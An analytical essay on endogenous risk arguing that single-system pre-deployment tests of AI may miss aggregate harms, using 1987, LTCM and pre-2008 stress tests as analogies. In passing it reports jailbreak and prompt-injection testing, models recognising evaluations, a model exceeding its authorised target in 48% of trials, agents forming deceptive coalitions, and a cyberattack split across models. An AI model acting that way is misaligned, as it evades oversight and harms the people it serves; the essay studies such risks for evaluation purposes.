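# Endogenous risk and the limits of testing AI systems before deployment

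## The argument and the terms it uses

Endogenous risk is risk from shocks that a system's participants generate or amplify by reacting to one another. Exogenous risk comes from outside shocks that do not depend on what the participants do. The distinction comes from financial economics, where some economists argue that crises arise largely inside the market, and that measurements that treat the danger as external mislead the people who rely on them. The same reasoning may apply to AI systems once many of them act in the same markets and networks. If it does, testing each system before release could fail to measure the risk they pose together.

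A thousand manufacturers could each use an AI agent, a program that plans and acts on its own through other software, to buy parts, and all the agents could run on one model. Nothing prevents this today, since the AI developer Anthropic makes its Fable 5.2 model available to all users, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The same test results apply to every firm that builds on such a model.

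Each agent orders an extra month's stock when deliveries slow down, as any purchasing manager would approve. A fire then closes one supplier's factory for a week. Deliveries slow, a thousand agents order extra stock, the remaining factories fall behind, deliveries slow further, and the agents order again. The exogenous fire stops only a week's output, but the shortage that follows is mostly endogenous and may last for months, even though no agent malfunctions and nobody misuses one.

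Aggregate risk is the risk of harm from all deployed systems taken together; economists call its financial counterpart systemic risk. The shortage is one form of aggregate risk. It arises through feedback, a loop in which systems react to a condition that their own reactions change. A simpler form is a shared fault, an error that many deployed systems have in common because they use the same or similar models. For example, if the model misreads a common date format, a thousand firms order for the wrong month on the same morning, without any feedback between their systems.

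### What developers test before release

In pre-deployment testing, an AI system's developer or an outside evaluator assesses the system before release. The leading developers publish the results in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, covers seven areas, including cyberattack skills, alignment and the model's welfare. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house, and the evaluation group METR checked Anthropic's judgement on automated AI research. Most safety tests reported in system cards are capability evaluations, adversarial tests or behavioural tests.

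A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when it tries. Evaluators set it tasks, often with its safeguards off, score the attempts, and compare the scores with a threshold in the developer's safety policy to assign the model a level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts that model at the Critical level for cybersecurity because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of cyber skill. Anthropic likewise judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one.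 OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, sorts its capability tests into biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

In adversarial testing, people or attacker models try to make the system misbehave. They write jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around its training to refuse, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a web page or an email for an agent to read. The result is the share of attacks that fail. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used a fixed set of jailbreaks, half of them from an attacker model that was not used in training, and a harder test with attackers that adapt over a conversation. In the harder test, the model succeeds at a budget of *n* attempts only if it withstands all *n*. Its success rate against instructions hidden in third-party content was 99.79% per query, up from 96.23%.

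Behavioural tests record what a model does when it has some latitude and no one is attacking it. They produce a rate, which is usually compared with an earlier model's. OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test gave the models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would exceed their instructions. OpenAI reports that, without production safeguards, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

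In this argument, a system passes tests like these when its results satisfy the developer's own standard for release, so a pass depends on judgement as much as on scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, without the extra safeguards it has in production, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model in the comparison. Anthropic still released the model, with those safeguards in place.

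Critics also complain that models can tell when someone is testing them. On the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, an inspection of the model's internal states tied its awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. Different tests can also rank models differently. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ranked twelve models on each of four safety benchmarks. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.10, which gives no evidence that the rankings agree. OpenAI amended the GPT-6 Astra card six days after publication to warn that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not show that the model is reliable in every setting. These complaints all concern how well a test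 measures one system, but the argument from endogenous risk would stand even if every score were exact.

### Single-system tests and population tests

A single-system test examines one AI system with all other systems absent or held fixed. A population test runs many AI systems together and lets them react to one another. For the purchasing agent, a single-system test might fix the delivery delay at ten days, whatever the agent does, and measure how much it orders. A population test would connect a thousand agents to one simulated supplier and let the delay grow with their total orders, so only this test would include the feedback loop between orders and delays.

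*Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) separates risks that come from one agent's contact with its tools and surroundings from risks that come from agents communicating with, imitating and influencing one another. A realistic test can still be a single-system test, even if it gives the agent a browser, a file system and a long memory. OpenAI's adaptive attackers are a borderline case because they respond to the model's answers, but they stand in for a hostile user rather than for the other systems the model will work beside.

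Some developers have begun to include other agents in their tests. Anthropic lists multi-agent tests for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 under capabilities, which measure how well the model performs when several agents share the work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* has a section on unintended communication between agents, which covers whether the model engages with messages from outside agents it was not supposed to deal with.

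### The four premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. In finance, participants' reactions to one another produce much of the systemic risk, and measurements that ignore those reactions mislead.
2. Widely deployed AI systems meet the same conditions.
3. Pre-deployment tests examine a system with the others absent or held fixed.
4. A measurement taken that way gives no information about aggregate risk.

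The conclusion is that pre-deployment testing is uninformative about aggregate risk.

The conclusion follows from premises 3 and 4 alone. The comparison with finance is the reason to believe premise 4. If measurements that ignored reactions failed in markets, and AI deployments resemble markets, then such measurements should fail for AI too.

Premise 1 concerns a spiral in which a falling price forces traders with similar risk limits to sell, which lowers the price further. For premise 2 to hold, AI systems must resemble those traders in the features that produce the spiral. They must respond to a shared condition, and their combined responses must be large enough to push that condition further in the direction it was already moving. The purchasing agents meet these requirements by construction. A thousand agents that each summarise a different firm's meetings would not, because no agent's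 summary changes what the others have to summarise. Premise 2 could therefore hold for some deployments but not others.

Premise 3 is close to accurate as a generalisation about practice. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that AI systems are "developed and tested in isolation". This had changed somewhat by early 2026, when Li and colleagues catalogued 40 safety benchmarks for agents and found nine that deal mainly with risks from several agents interacting. All nine run in sandboxes, which are closed environments with a restricted set of tools, and none of the 40 benchmarks tests whether one agent's failure cascades through others. So the premise has exceptions, but none yet covers the kind of event in the purchasing example.

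Premise 4 is the step most open to dispute, and it does not come directly from finance. It concerns measurements that give no information, which is a different defect from the misleading measurements in premise 1. A thermometer that always reads ten degrees low misleads anyone who trusts it but is still useful to someone who knows the error, whereas one with a painted-on needle is useless to both. Which defect pre-deployment tests have, if they have either, depends on what "uninformative" means in the conclusion.

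### Three readings of "uninformative"

Let *H* be a serious aggregate harm, such as a months-long shortage of parts, and let *t* be the result of a pre-deployment test on the model the agents share.

On the no-information reading, no test result should change anyone's estimate of aggregate risk. In symbols, P(*H* | *t*) = P(*H*) for every possible *t*. A regulator who learns that the purchasing model passed or failed every test should keep the same estimate of the chance of a shortage. Requiring such tests would therefore not help the regulator judge aggregate risk.

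The insufficiency reading is the weaker claim that a test result may shift the estimate of aggregate risk but does not determine it. The probability of harm also depends on conditions *c* that the test leaves out, such as the number of agents and the spare capacity in the factories, so P(*H* | *t*, *c*) can be low under some conditions and high under others for the same *t*. A model that passes might cause no trouble when ten firms use it but a long shortage when a thousand do. A regulator who accepts this reading has a reason to keep the tests and also look for evidence about the conditions.

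On the misleading reading, a pass is associated with higher aggregate risk than a fail, that is, P(*H* | pass) > P(*H* | fail). For example, firms might all adopt the purchasing model with the best test results, filling the market with identical agents that reorder at the same moment. A regulator would then have to treat good results as a reason to check more closely how many firms had adopted the model.

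The no-information and misleading readings contradict each other. If a pass goes with higher risk, then a pass is evidence about risk, and anyone who knows the direction of the link can use it. The insufficiency reading is compatible with either. Moving from "the tests are misleading" to "the tests provide no information" therefore changes the claim, even if both sound like general criticisms of the tests.

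### Who holds that safe agents can form an unsafe system

Some AI researchers already defend the idea behind the argument, that a system can be unsafe even if each agent in it is safe. In a report published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond and forty-three colleagues argue that capable agents can together produce disastrous outcomes even when each is aligned with the person or organisation it serves and their objectives are very similar. They add that small errors that are tolerable in one agent may compound through feedback. They also describe deliberate misuse, in which someone could split a cyberattack into steps that look harmless and give each step to a different model. Models that evaluators had separately judged safe would then carry out the attack together.

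Hammond and colleagues recommend further testing, and they argue that evaluations of dangerous capabilities must begin to take account of other agents. This recommendation fits the insufficiency reading, because it would be odd to extend existing evaluations to groups of agents if one thought them worthless.

Pierucci and colleagues similarly claim that agents that avoid deceptive coalitions when evaluated alone may form them once they join a communication network. To support the general point, they cite experiments on populations of AI agents, including one in which a collective bias appeared although the agents had shown none individually.

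Li and colleagues use the strongest wording. They write that collusion, cascading failures and leaks of information between agents "cannot be predicted from single-agent safety evaluations". They say this while defining multi-agent risk as a category, and they did not test it. The four benchmarks in their experiment cover misuse, prompt injection and goal misalignment. Their wording also leaves open the possibility that single-agent evaluations give some information about multi-agent risks, just as a patient's blood pressure helps a doctor estimate the risk of a stroke even though it can't show whether the patient will have one.

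## Endogenous risk in finance

Premise 1 comes from Danielsson and Shin's *Endogenous Risk* (2002), which argues that endogenous risk does the greatest damage in financial markets. They say this risk arises when individuals react to their environment and their actions also affect that environment. Neither condition is enough on its own. A farmer who harvests early because of a storm forecast reacts to the weather but cannot change it, and a driver who never checks the traffic adds to it without reacting to it. Both conditions held on London's Millennium Bridge on its opening day in 2000, when pedestrians adjusted their footing to its sway and so made it sway more.

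Danielsson and Shin compare exogenous risk to roulette and endogenous risk to poker. Bets do not affect where a roulette ball lands, so anyone who records enough spins can estimate the odds, and the estimates stay accurate however many gamblers use them. In poker, the outcome depends on the other players, who respond to what they see. They argue that the risk managers of the time treated markets like roulette, estimating probabilities from past prices as if nobody's trades influenced the next price. They concede that this does little harm while trading is orderly, but firms employ risk managers mainly for periods when it is not.

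Premise 1 makes one claim about the cause of crises and another about measurement, and each needs its own evidence.

### Portfolio insurance in 1987

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6%, still the largest one-day decline on record according to Bernhardt and Eckblad's *Stock Market Crash of 1987*. Danielsson and Shin favour an explanation centred on portfolio insurance, a trading strategy that pension funds and other large investors had adopted to limit their losses.

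The strategy imitates a put option, which limits its owner's losses by giving them the right to sell an asset at a fixed price. Exchanges offered such options only for established markets and fairly short periods, so fund managers copied their effect by trading. A formula derived from option pricing gave the amount of stock to hold at each price. That amount shrank as the price fell, so managers sold after every fall and bought after every rise.

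*Endogenous Extreme Events and the Dual Role of Prices* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2011) gives an example of a trader who copies a put option on a stock that starts at 100. The option has a fixed selling price of 90, and the trader adjusts the position once a week for twenty weeks. In the first version, the weekly price changes are random and do not depend on the trader. The price ends at 70.24, and the strategy gains 17.63, close to the 17.59 gain from buying the real option. The strategy would therefore have passed a test on prices like these.

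The second version has the same random shocks, but each sale also lowers the price in the following week. In week one the price falls 2.6% to 97.38, and the trader sells about a twentieth of a share. The random shock in week two is a gain of 1.4%, but the earlier sale turns it into a loss of 3.7%, and the price drops to 93.79. The trader then has to sell more, which lowers the price again. By the end of week four the stock trades at 52.13, compared with 95.62 without the feedback. After twenty weeks the strategy has gained 8.10 less than the option it was meant to copy.

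The price impact in this example is very large: selling a twentieth of a share lowers the price by 5%. For a longer simulation, Danielsson and colleagues cut the impact to a quarter of that size and let prices recover from each sale over thirty days. Daily volatility, the typical size of price changes, still rose from 1.3% to 2.2%. Kurtosis, which measures how much of the variation comes from extreme changes, rose from 3, its value for a bell curve, to 15.4.

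According to Danielsson and Shin, funds that followed formal portfolio insurance programmes held about $100 billion in October 1987, or 3% of the stock market. Danielsson's (2024) lecture slides, *Endogenous Risk*, give a lower figure of $60–90 billion. The market's decline started with ordinary news. On Wednesday, October 14, the government announced a larger trade deficit than expected, and members of Congress were filing a bill to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers, the presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) reported. By Friday's close the market had lost about 10%. Under their formulas, portfolio insurers should have sold about $12 billion over those three days, but they had sold only about $4 billion, partly because many of them adjusted their holdings only once a day to save on trading costs.

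About $8 billion of selling was therefore still to come on Monday, and other investors knew it. Carlson (2007), in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, reports that some institutions sold early to get ahead of the insurers. Many stocks did not open for the first hour that morning. The futures market, where most insurers traded, opened on time with heavy selling. Traders who profit from gaps between futures and stock prices then sold stocks, which spread the selling to the New York Stock Exchange. As stocks opened lower, the insurers' programs called for more sales. One institution sold $1.1 billion of stock in thirteen blocks. By the close, the S&P 500 index had fallen about 20% and the futures contract on it 29%.

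Both conditions for endogenous risk held that day. The Task Force on Market Mechanisms calculated that investors lost $1 trillion although only 3% of all publicly traded shares changed hands. It also found that portfolio insurance had encouraged risk-taking before the crash. Pension funds had moved more money into stocks because they expected the strategy to get them out quickly if prices fell. The strategy's apparent safety thus increased the amount investors would later try to sell.

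A week before the crash, Carlson notes, the *Wall Street Journal* reported concerns that portfolio insurance could turn a decline into a rout. Those concerns came from considering what would happen if many investors followed the strategy at once, not from testing it on past prices.

Investigators disagreed about how much portfolio insurance contributed to the crash. Portfolio insurers made roughly 40% of the futures sales on October 19, excluding sales by market makers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that their selling had worsened the decline. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's inquiry called it one source of selling among many. The acting chairman of the futures regulator went further and testified that trading patterns did not match the supposed spiral. Stocks had also become expensive by historical standards, so part of the fall may have been a correction that would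 have happened anyway.

*Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions* (Shiller, 1988) reports a survey of investors taken just after the crash. Only 5.5% of the institutions said they used portfolio insurance, while 10.2% had some policy of selling to stop losses. Shiller noted that investors had followed such policies long before anyone programmed them. He thought a better explanation might be that many people already expected a crash, took the previous week's falls as its beginning, and sold. Computer programs matter less in his account, but it still involves feedback, because investors sold in response to falling prices and made them fall further. Of the critics, only the futures regulator's chairman disputed the spiral itself.

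### Long-Term Capital Management in 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund that bought bonds and other assets that looked cheap and bet against similar ones that looked expensive. It profited when the two prices moved closer together. The gains on each trade were tiny, so the fund borrowed heavily to multiply them. According to Danielsson, in September 1997 it had $6.7 billion of its own capital and positions worth $126.4 billion, 19 times as much.

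A fund with that much debt may have to sell when prices fall. Danielsson illustrates this with a bank that is allowed to hold assets worth at most five times its capital. It owns 100 shares at $10 each, financed with $800 of debt and $200 of capital. If the price falls to $9, the assets are worth $900 but the debt is still $800, so the capital has halved to $100 and the ratio has risen to nine. To get back to five, the bank must sell $400 of shares. If its sales push the price down further, each round of selling causes losses that force another round, and the price settles at about $8.49. The initial fall was $1 and the total fall is $1.51, so the multiplier, the factor by which feedback enlarges an initial shock, is about 1.5.

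LTCM's success had attracted imitators among other hedge funds and banks' own trading desks. As they crowded into the same trades, profit margins shrank and many borrowed more to compensate. In July 1998 the investment bank Salomon Brothers disbanded its bond arbitrage desk. Danielsson and Shin treat this as a milestone in the reversal that followed, in which traders unwound such positions and moved prices against everyone who still held them. Lenders then demanded more collateral from the losing funds, which had to sell positions to raise it, causing further losses. Russia's default in August set off a panic. In the first three weeks of September LTCM's capital fell from $2.3 billion to $600 million, and the Federal Reserve organised a $3.6 billion rescue.

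Standard calculations did not show this. Value-at-risk (VaR), the measure most financial firms used, is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, for example on one day in a hundred. Danielsson reports that this method put the chance of LTCM losing all its capital within a year at about one in 10²⁴. Danielsson and Shin conclude that, with so much debt and so many copied positions, a collapse was nearly certain once a small shock occurred. They reached that conclusion after the event, and a single collapse cannot establish how likely it was, but it does show that the VaR estimate was far too low.

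Many investors had borrowed yen cheaply to buy dollar assets, and in the week of October 5 that same autumn they rushed to close those trades. The dollar fell by roughly 15% against the yen that week but by less than 2% against the German mark. News about the American economy should have moved both rates, so the gap suggests that most of the fall against the yen came from traders getting out of the same position together.

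### A model of risk and bank capital

In *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2010) turn this mechanism into a model with an exact solution. It contains financial institutions, called banks here, and value investors, who buy more as the price drops below what they think the asset is worth. Each bank must keep its value-at-risk no higher than its capital, so it has to sell when its capital shrinks or when it expects prices to become more volatile. The banks are otherwise indifferent to risk, so any amplification must come from the value-at-risk limit.

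The amount that banks hold depends on the volatility they perceive, and the amount they hold affects how volatile prices actually are. The solution is a fixed point, a state that reproduces itself. The volatility that banks expect leads them to trade in a way that produces exactly that volatility. If *V* is the banks' total capital and σ the volatility of prices, the condition is

σ = ησ_z + (*V*/α²δ) × (σ + *V* · dσ/d*V*).

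The first term, ησ_z, is fundamental volatility, which would exist without any banks. The rest is the banks' contribution. It has one part for the effect of gains and losses on what banks can afford to hold, and another for the change in expected volatility as capital changes. The parameter α measures how tight the VaR limit is, and δ measures the size of the value-investor sector. (The chapter prints this equation without the division by α²δ, but its solution requires it.)

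The solution is

σ(*V*) = ησ_z · *w* · exp(−*w*) · Ei(*w*), with *w* = α²δ/*V*.

Ei is the exponential integral, which mathematical software can evaluate, and *w* is the size of the value investors relative to the banks. The chapter's parameters are α = 5, δ = 0.5, η = 1 and σ_z = 0.4. These give a fundamental volatility of 40% a year and *w* = 12.5/*V*. For example, at *V* = 12.5, *w* is 1 and Ei(1) is 1.895, so volatility is 0.4 × 1 × 0.368 × 1.895, or about 28%.

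| Bank capital *V* | *w* | Volatility σ |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.50 | 5.5% |
| 12.5 | 1.00 | 27.9% |
| 9.3 | 1.34 | 39.9% |
| 4.1 | 3.05 | 59.4% |
| 1 | 12.50 | 43.9% |

The fixed point is easy to check at the peak near *V* = 4.1, where the curve is flat and the term for changing expectations drops out. The banks contribute 59.4 divided by 3.05, or about 19 percentage points. Adding the fundamental 40 gives the 59.4% that the banks expected, within rounding.

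Banks with plenty of capital absorb shocks by buying what others want to sell, which keeps volatility below its fundamental level. As their capital falls, they become less able to do this, and once it is below about 9.3, their forced sales make prices more volatile than they would be without banks. When banks have almost no capital left, they are too small to affect prices much, and volatility returns towards 40%.

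Danielsson and colleagues chose these parameters to illustrate the mechanism rather than estimating them from data, and they report that almost any others give the same shape. The exact percentages therefore mean little, and at the upper end they become unrealistic, since the formula gives zero volatility at a capital of about 33.6. Some outside evidence supports the role of capital. A study of German banks, reviewed in *Stress-testing macro stress testing* (Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, 2012), found that a change in monetary policy can have six times the effect when the banking system is short of capital.

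### Why calm data understate risk

Suppose an analyst in this model estimates volatility from past prices while bank capital is 25. The estimate of 5.5% correctly describes those prices. But if the banks then lose half their capital, volatility is five times as high, and near the peak of the volatility curve it is almost eleven times as high. Even a long run of calm prices contains no observations from that part of the curve.

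Banks can also borrow more when markets are calm. In the model, the ratio of a bank's assets to its capital is one divided by its value-at-risk, which rises and falls with volatility. A bank can therefore hold nearly eleven times as many assets per dollar of capital at 5.5% volatility as at 59.4%. The low volatility estimate loosens this limit when a loss of capital would raise volatility the most.

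The same thing happens to correlations. In a version of the model with two unrelated securities, their prices begin to move together once banks run short of capital, because the banks have to sell both. An investor who diversified across the two because their past prices were uncorrelated would lose that protection in a crisis.

Danielsson and colleagues think that treating risk as exogenous is fairly harmless on perhaps 99.9% of trading days, but that the remaining days matter most for financial stability. More data would not solve the problem quickly, because they count fewer than a dozen episodes of extreme international turmoil in about fifty years, each with its own causes. They also expect models built on recent prices to understate the risk ahead before a crisis and exaggerate it during one.

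Even so, the calm estimate is informative. An analyst who knew the curve could use a volatility of 5.5% to infer the level of bank capital, and from that how much banks were borrowing. The estimate is like the thermometer that always reads ten degrees low, except that the size of the error depends on the temperature. It misleads people who treat it as a forecast for all conditions.

The model is calmest when banks have the most capital and are furthest from the peak, so it does not show that calm makes a crisis more likely. To explain how calm leads to crisis, Danielsson and colleagues draw on the economist Hyman Minsky, who argued that institutions respond to long stability by taking on more risk. The model captures part of this, because borrowing rises as volatility falls. But for a given amount of bank capital, volatility in the model is the same after one quiet year as after ten.

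The historical evidence on this point is limited. Carlson shows that the volatility implied by option prices stayed around 25% from July 1987 until mid-October, then reached about 150% on October 20, so the options market gave little warning. Alfaro and Drehmann, in *Macro stress tests and crises*, studied 43 banking crises in 30 countries since 1974. In 29 of them, the economy had grown by more than 2% a year on average over the previous three years. Strong growth therefore does not rule out a crisis, but because the sample excludes periods of strong growth that no crisis followed, it cannot show whether such growth makes a crisis more likely.

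### Prudent banks and the fallacy of composition

Microprudential supervision examines each institution on its own. According to Danielsson and colleagues, it assumes that the financial system is safe if every institution is safe. They call this a fallacy of composition, the mistake of concluding that a whole has a property because each of its parts has it.

A bank that sells risky assets when it reaches its VaR limit is behaving prudently, and a supervisor who looked only at that bank would approve. But if many banks hold similar assets under similar limits, each sale lowers the value of the others' holdings. Their capital falls and their measured risk rises. Some then reach their own limits and sell too, so the rule that protects one bank spreads its losses to the others. Danielsson, Shin and several other economists criticised the Basel II rules on bank capital on these grounds in 2001,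 before the rules took effect.

A British example shows that a test can become part of the feedback. Regulators required life insurance companies to show that they would remain solvent if the stock market fell a further 25%. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, share prices were already falling, and insurers close to failing the test would have had to sell shares into a weak market. Danielsson and Shin recount that the authorities suspended the test for several weeks and loosened it in 2002 to prevent forced sales. The test could be accurate about each company and still be dangerous, because bad results would make many companies sell at the same time.

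Macroprudential supervision, which looks at the system as a whole, tries to deal with such effects. Danielsson and colleagues recommend that banks build up extra capital in booms and use it in downturns. To explain why banks must be free to use it, they borrow a story from the economist Charles Goodhart. A traveller arrives at a station late at night and finds one taxi, but the driver refuses to take him because a local rule requires a taxi to be there at all times.

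Measurements of individual banks are still useful despite the fallacy. Volatility in the model depends on *V*, the sum of all the banks' capital, which a supervisor could obtain by examining the banks one at a time and adding up the results. But judging aggregate risk in the model also requires the curve that links total capital to volatility, which the supervisor could not get from separate examinations.

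### Stress tests before 2008

A stress test estimates how institutions would fare in a severe but plausible scenario, such as a deep recession. By the early 2000s, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and many central banks were running macro stress tests, which cover a group of banks. Borio and colleagues, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, explain that most of these tests ran a shock through a model of the economy and estimated the losses on banks' existing loans and investments. The tests often stopped there. Only the more sophisticated ones tried to include the banks' effects on one another or on the economy, and only in part. A macro stress test could therefore cover an entire banking system and still leave out its reactions, much as a single-system test does.

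The results were badly wrong. On August 19, 2008, the IMF reported of Iceland that "stress tests suggest that the system is resilient", and Alfaro and Drehmann date the country's banking crisis to the same quarter. More than a third of the countries in their study had published IMF stress tests between 2005 and mid-2007. The overwhelming majority of those tests had found the banks robust even in very severe scenarios, though not all of these countries later had a full banking crisis.

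Alfaro and Drehmann built a simple stress test for each of 43 crises, using only data available beforehand. Each test forecast economic growth from its own past and then applied the worst surprise in that country's record. In 67% of the cases, including all eleven crises that began in 2007 or 2008, the simulated fall in growth was milder than the real one.

Stress tests did much better when the economy was already weak. After three years of low growth, the simulated scenario was severe enough in 9 of 14 cases, compared with 5 of 29 after high growth. In their review of the field, Borio and colleagues similarly consider macro stress tests poor at giving early warning in quiet times but quite effective for managing a crisis, when the main risks are already visible. These findings suggest that such tests carry some information.

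The record also does not prove that missing feedback was the tests' main fault. Alfaro and Drehmann list other problems: scenarios that were too mild, statistical relationships that broke down in the crisis, and losses on foreign assets that tests of the domestic economy did not cover. Their simulations also leave out feedback, so they cannot isolate its effect. In a model of Austrian banks that Borio and colleagues describe, defaults spreading from one bank to another mattered much less than the exposures the banks had in common. But that model traced unpaid debts between banks, and prices can spiral downward without any bank defaulting on another.

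Economists also disagree about measures of systemic risk based on market prices. Danielsson and colleagues call these measures highly unreliable because they depend heavily on the choice of model and rely mostly on data from calm periods. Acharya, Engle and Pierret report better results in *Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests*, which compares regulators' stress tests with a simple method that uses public market data to forecast each firm's capital shortfall in a severe downturn. The two approaches projected similar losses, and both related well to actual outcomes. These findings need not conflict, since estimating firms' losses in a downturn is easier than predicting one.

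The evidence for premise 1 shows that measurements that ignored reactions misled people before the crises of 1987, 1998 and 2008. It is less certain how much of each crisis came from those reactions. The case for a large share is strongest for 1998, when many funds had used borrowed money to make the same trades.

### When exogenous risk is a fair assumption

Danielsson and Shin write that it is appropriate to treat risk as exogenous, and to estimate it from past data, when traders hold different opinions and their positions reflect this. The Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, whose guiding idea is endogenous risk, explains that the same event usually leads some people to buy and others to sell, so their reactions cancel out. A trader who is small relative to the market can also ignore the effect of his own trades, provided that few others are following the same strategy.

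Risk managers therefore need to measure how similar traders' positions are. According to Danielsson and Shin, endogenous risk is most likely when a widely held view about where prices are heading has led many traders into the same positions. Risk managers needed to know how much money was following portfolio insurance in 1987 and how many other funds had copied LTCM's trades in 1998, but they could not work out either number from past prices.

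They also want stress tests to model explicitly how other market participants respond to a shock, using economic models in which prices and trades determine each other. A bank that simulates a shock to its portfolio should not assume that all other market conditions stay the same, because these responses may make the shock much larger. The portfolio insurance example shows that including them can take only a small change to a model. Its two versions have the same trading rule, option formula and random shocks, and differ only in whether this week's sales affect next week's price.

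## Shared faults and feedback

Most of the finance cases combine a shared strategy with feedback, so it is hard to tell how much harm either would have done alone. With AI systems the two can occur separately. The misread date format is a shared fault that involves no feedback. The parts shortage comes from feedback, and it would still happen with a thousand agents running on a thousand different models if each ordered extra stock when deliveries slowed.

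Discussions of systemic risk from AI often don't separate shared faults from feedback. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) derives a single measure that combines herding among trading algorithms with predictions that move the market they predict. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates the two when explaining how a group of agents can agree on a wrong answer. The group's final vote can be unanimous because agents that share a model each make the same mistake independently, or because agents with different answers drop them to match what the others seem to think.

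### The mathematics of a shared fault

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, treat both mechanisms in one model. They work in the US Federal Reserve System, and they call a population of AI agents a fleet. In its simplest form, the loss from agent *k* is

*L*ₖ = *J* + *ξ*ₖ.

The common shock *J*, such as a fault in a model that every agent uses, hits all the agents at once. It equals *M* with probability *p* and zero otherwise. The agent's own loss, *ξ*ₖ, has mean *μ* and is independent of the other agents' losses.

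Nagaraj and Lee measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss over a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. Value-at-risk, the measure that failed at LTCM, gives only the loss at which those worst cases begin. Expected shortfall also reflects how bad they are. For a loss *Y* and a level *τ*, which is 0.95 if the worst 5% of cases count, the definition is

ES_τ(*Y*) = 1/(1 − *τ*) × ∫ VaR_u(*Y*) d*u*, with *u* running from *τ* to 1.

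Their theorem concerns the average loss per agent. As the fleet grows, the expected shortfall of that average approaches

*Mp*/(1 − *τ*) + *μ*,

provided that *p* is no larger than 1 − *τ*. The agents' own losses average out to *μ*, as coin tosses average out to half heads, but the common shock does not average out because there is only one of it. The number of agents does not appear in the result.

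Suppose each agent loses 100 if the shared fault occurs, the fault has a 1% chance of occurring, and there are no other sources of loss. The mean loss per agent is then 1. The worst 5% of cases include the 1% with the fault and 4% with no loss, so the average loss per agent across them is 100 / 5 = 20. This tail average is the same for one agent, a thousand or a million. Value-at-risk at the same level is zero, since more than 95% of cases involve no loss.

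Suppose each agent still has a 1% chance of losing 100, but the failures are independent. In a fleet of a thousand, ten agents fail on average, and about 17 fail in the worst 5% of cases. The mean loss per agent is still 1, but in those worst cases it is only about 1.7. With 100,000 agents, the loss per agent in the worst 5% of cases drops below 1.1. A test of any single agent would find the same 1% failure rate in both fleets.

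The result is well established in finance. In similar models of loan portfolios, individual defaults average out, but a factor that affects every borrower does not. Its implications for AI depend on how often many systems share a fault. Nagaraj and Lee chose their parameters for illustration and say that estimating them from real deployments is an open problem.

### How often different models make the same mistake

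Firms that buy models from different developers might expect their errors to be independent, but measurements show that they usually aren't.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used data from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. For 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

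Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of its applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Not all of these rejections reflect shared error, because even perfect screeners would all reject a plainly unqualified applicant.

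More recent models show the same tendency. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied language models as judges that decide which of two responses is better. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had an average error correlation of 0.21. To convert this into a number of independent judges, Hossain and colleagues use

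*n*_eff = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* their average error correlation. Ten judges at 0.21 carry about as much independent evidence as 3.5. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4. As *n* grows, *n*_eff approaches 1/*ρ*. At a correlation of 0.56, even a million judges would be worth fewer than two independent ones, for the same reason that a larger fleet does not reduce a common shock.

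Changing supplier made little difference to the average correlation, which was 0.42 between leading models from different suppliers and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small one, so mixing strong and weak models gave much more independent evidence than mixing suppliers. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulated financial markets. After allowing for the models' common response to an asset's underlying value, it found that two models' capability predicted how similarly they behaved, but sharing a supplier did not.

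But models with highly correlated errors can still fail together less often if they are more accurate. The three leading judges were right 92% of the time on average, and the small ones, given the same prompt, 66%. At those accuracies and correlations, two leading judges would both be wrong on about 5% of questions, and two small ones on about 16%. Better models make fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors is common to all of them.

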